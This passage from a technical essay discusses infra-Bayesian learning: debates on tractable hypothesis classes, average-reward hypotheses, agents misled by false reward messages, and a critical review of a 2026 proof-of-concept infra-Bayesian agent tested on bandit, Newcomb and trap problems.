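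Matolcsi writes that the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is to find a hypothesis class small enough for an agent to use, but broad enough to contain a hypothesis close to each environment the agent is likely to meet. He doubts that theory can reveal much about which classes are realistic, and he calls the general guarantees proved by 2023 "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Kosoy replies that it is natural to assume a prior can be both rich and tractable. She cites deep learning as evidence, since its simple algorithms perform well across many domains. She also suggests that an agent could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically, as people seem to do. Her arguments make it more plausible that a suitable class exists, but neither she nor Matolcsi identifies one.

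Later work has improved the regret term. The bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author is Appel, are only somewhat looser than those for the classical decision-estimation coefficient. The paper's algorithm forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them, so the two approaches are more similar than one would think from the dispute between Demski and Kosoy. However, a better regret bound doesn't narrow the gap between V_h and g.

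### Hypotheses about average reward

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of is to add hypotheses that limit bad luck in general. In all of them the stove always burns, and everything else brings at least c a day on average, with a different c in each. If the rest of the day brings 6, the hypothesis with c = 5.9 contains the truth and has a worst-case value of 5.9. The agent could then touch the stove on at most about one day in ten.

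The average is hard to define. A hypothesis might require at least 35 good days in every 100. But suppose good and bad days come in runs that double in length, with one good day, two bad, four good, eight bad and so on. Once the bad runs last more than 100 days, every hypothesis that requires some good days in each 100 is false, and a longer window only delays this. If good days bring 10 and bad ones bring 0, the average reward so far never falls below 3.33. The agent can touch the stove every day and still average at least 2.33, but the hypotheses that remain true guarantee nothing.

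Averaging over the agent's whole life, with each round weighted by the discount factor γ, would avoid fixed windows, but the hypothesis would then depend on γ. The definition of learnability doesn't allow this, because it keeps the hypotheses fixed while γ goes to 1, so that the agent has more and more time to test them. Matolcsi gives an example of a hypothesis that depends on γ: the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and turns things to gold after that.

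For γ = 0.9999, the agent would have to burn itself 5,000 times to find out. Those rounds carry 39% of the total weight of all its rounds, and this percentage stays about the same however patient the agent is. If the hypothesis instead required 10,000 burns at every γ, a test would take 63% of the weight at γ = 0.9999 but only 1% at γ = 0.999999, so a patient enough agent would lose little by testing it.

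This shows that a theory can't admit every hypothesis that depends on γ, but not that lifetime averages are harmful. In a class where the stove always burns and only c varies, never touching the stove is the best policy under every hypothesis, so an agent could meet the guarantee for all of them at once. To use this, someone would have to extend the definition of learnability and find a rule that admits such averages but excludes the stove that turns things to gold. Matolcsi saw no way to make the proposal work, though he thought it might be useful later.

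### Misleading messages

An infra-Bayesian agent can also fall for the false messages that promise future rewards for a costly action. This can happen if its prior favours hypotheses that force nature to announce a reward and then deliver it, and gives little weight to any other hypothesis that would produce messages. When a message appears, the agent reasons that an unconstrained nature would have sent more 1s, so it concludes that the promise is probably true and keeps playing Y. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this, as it might for a classical agent.

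The square-free example makes him somewhat more hopeful about the infra-Bayesian case. Suppose half the bits in the messages are 1s, spread evenly, and each 1 costs 10. A hypothesis that at most 51 of every 100 bits are 1s then has a worst-case cost of 5.1 a round, only 0.1 above the actual cost with X. The deceived classical agent lost about 0.16 a round, so a patient infra-Bayesian agent that learned this hypothesis could not be fooled as badly. If the hypothesis has very little prior weight, though, only an extremely patient agent gets this protection.

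### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles tasks with finitely many outcomes in which actions don't change any lasting state. The agent stores a finite list of measures with offsets, updates them after each observation, and picks the policy in a fixed list that has the highest worst-case value. The update doesn't create new corners in the set of measures, so the agent only needs to track the existing ones.

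The first test checked that the program matches a Bayesian agent when it has only one measure. In four problems with two arms, the two agents' regret curves coincided.

In the second test, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown mechanism could change both chances in every round, so past results couldn't be used to predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always took arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, so some took arm 1.

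The largest possible regret, measured against the better arm, is 0.3 a round for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. The infra-Bayesian agent does better by this measure because it takes arm 2, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would do the same. The worst-case rule also doesn't give the lowest possible regret here. An agent that took arm 2 with probability 0.625 and arm 1 otherwise would limit its regret to 0.19 a round, although its guaranteed reward would be lower.

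### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The third test used a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal at α = 0.55. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both below it, which is the better choice in each case. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box earns an average of $9 instead of $2.

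The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy also had a single known expected reward, so the worst-case rule had no effect, and any agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have made the same choices. The test shows that the program can represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy, but not that the agent can discover such an environment from experience. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in two other problems with predictors, including cases where the agent must randomize.

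### The trap test

In the last test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. The world was either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-looking arm also carried a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for both cases. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, which was either correct or badly wrong. Some of them always took the action with the highest expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling. The table gives each agent's total regret relative to the best policy for the actual world.

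| Agent | True share of risky worlds | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Bayesian, highest expected reward | 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Bayesian, highest expected reward | 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
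| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent had a large advantage only over Bayesian agents that gave a risky world a 1% prior when 99% of worlds were risky. The Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward did equally well when its prior was correct. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the same Bayesian agent, because the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm. Aryal and colleagues present this as the downside of its caution.

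The results fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. On that reading, each such pull costs 9.6 in a risky world, and each pull of the poorer arm costs 0.4 in a safe one. Caution then pays on average if the chance of a risky world is above

0.4/(0.4 + 9.6) = 4%.

A Bayesian agent with a prior of 10% would therefore also have avoided the trap once it knew which arm was which. The test included no prior between 1% and 99%, so it overstates how much a Bayesian agent needs to know to act safely.

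The tests favour an agent that maximizes its worst-case result. The designers judged agents largely by their worst results and specified in advance which bad outcomes the infra-Bayesian agent should prepare for. In the trap test, every agent had the true world among its hypotheses, so the Bayesian agents failed because of a wrong prior, not because they lacked a true hypothesis. The title's claim holds for the comparisons in the paper, but those comparisons don't test the main reason for using imprecise hypotheses.

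The program shows that a computer can perform the update and the worst-case choice on small problems. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, and that large hypothesis classes, continuous states and plans with several steps remain open problems. A run on the square-free sequence, with hypotheses that fix only the multiples of 4 and 9, would be a more direct test because it would show how often an actual algorithm plays Y when the guarantee allows Y in 59% of rounds.
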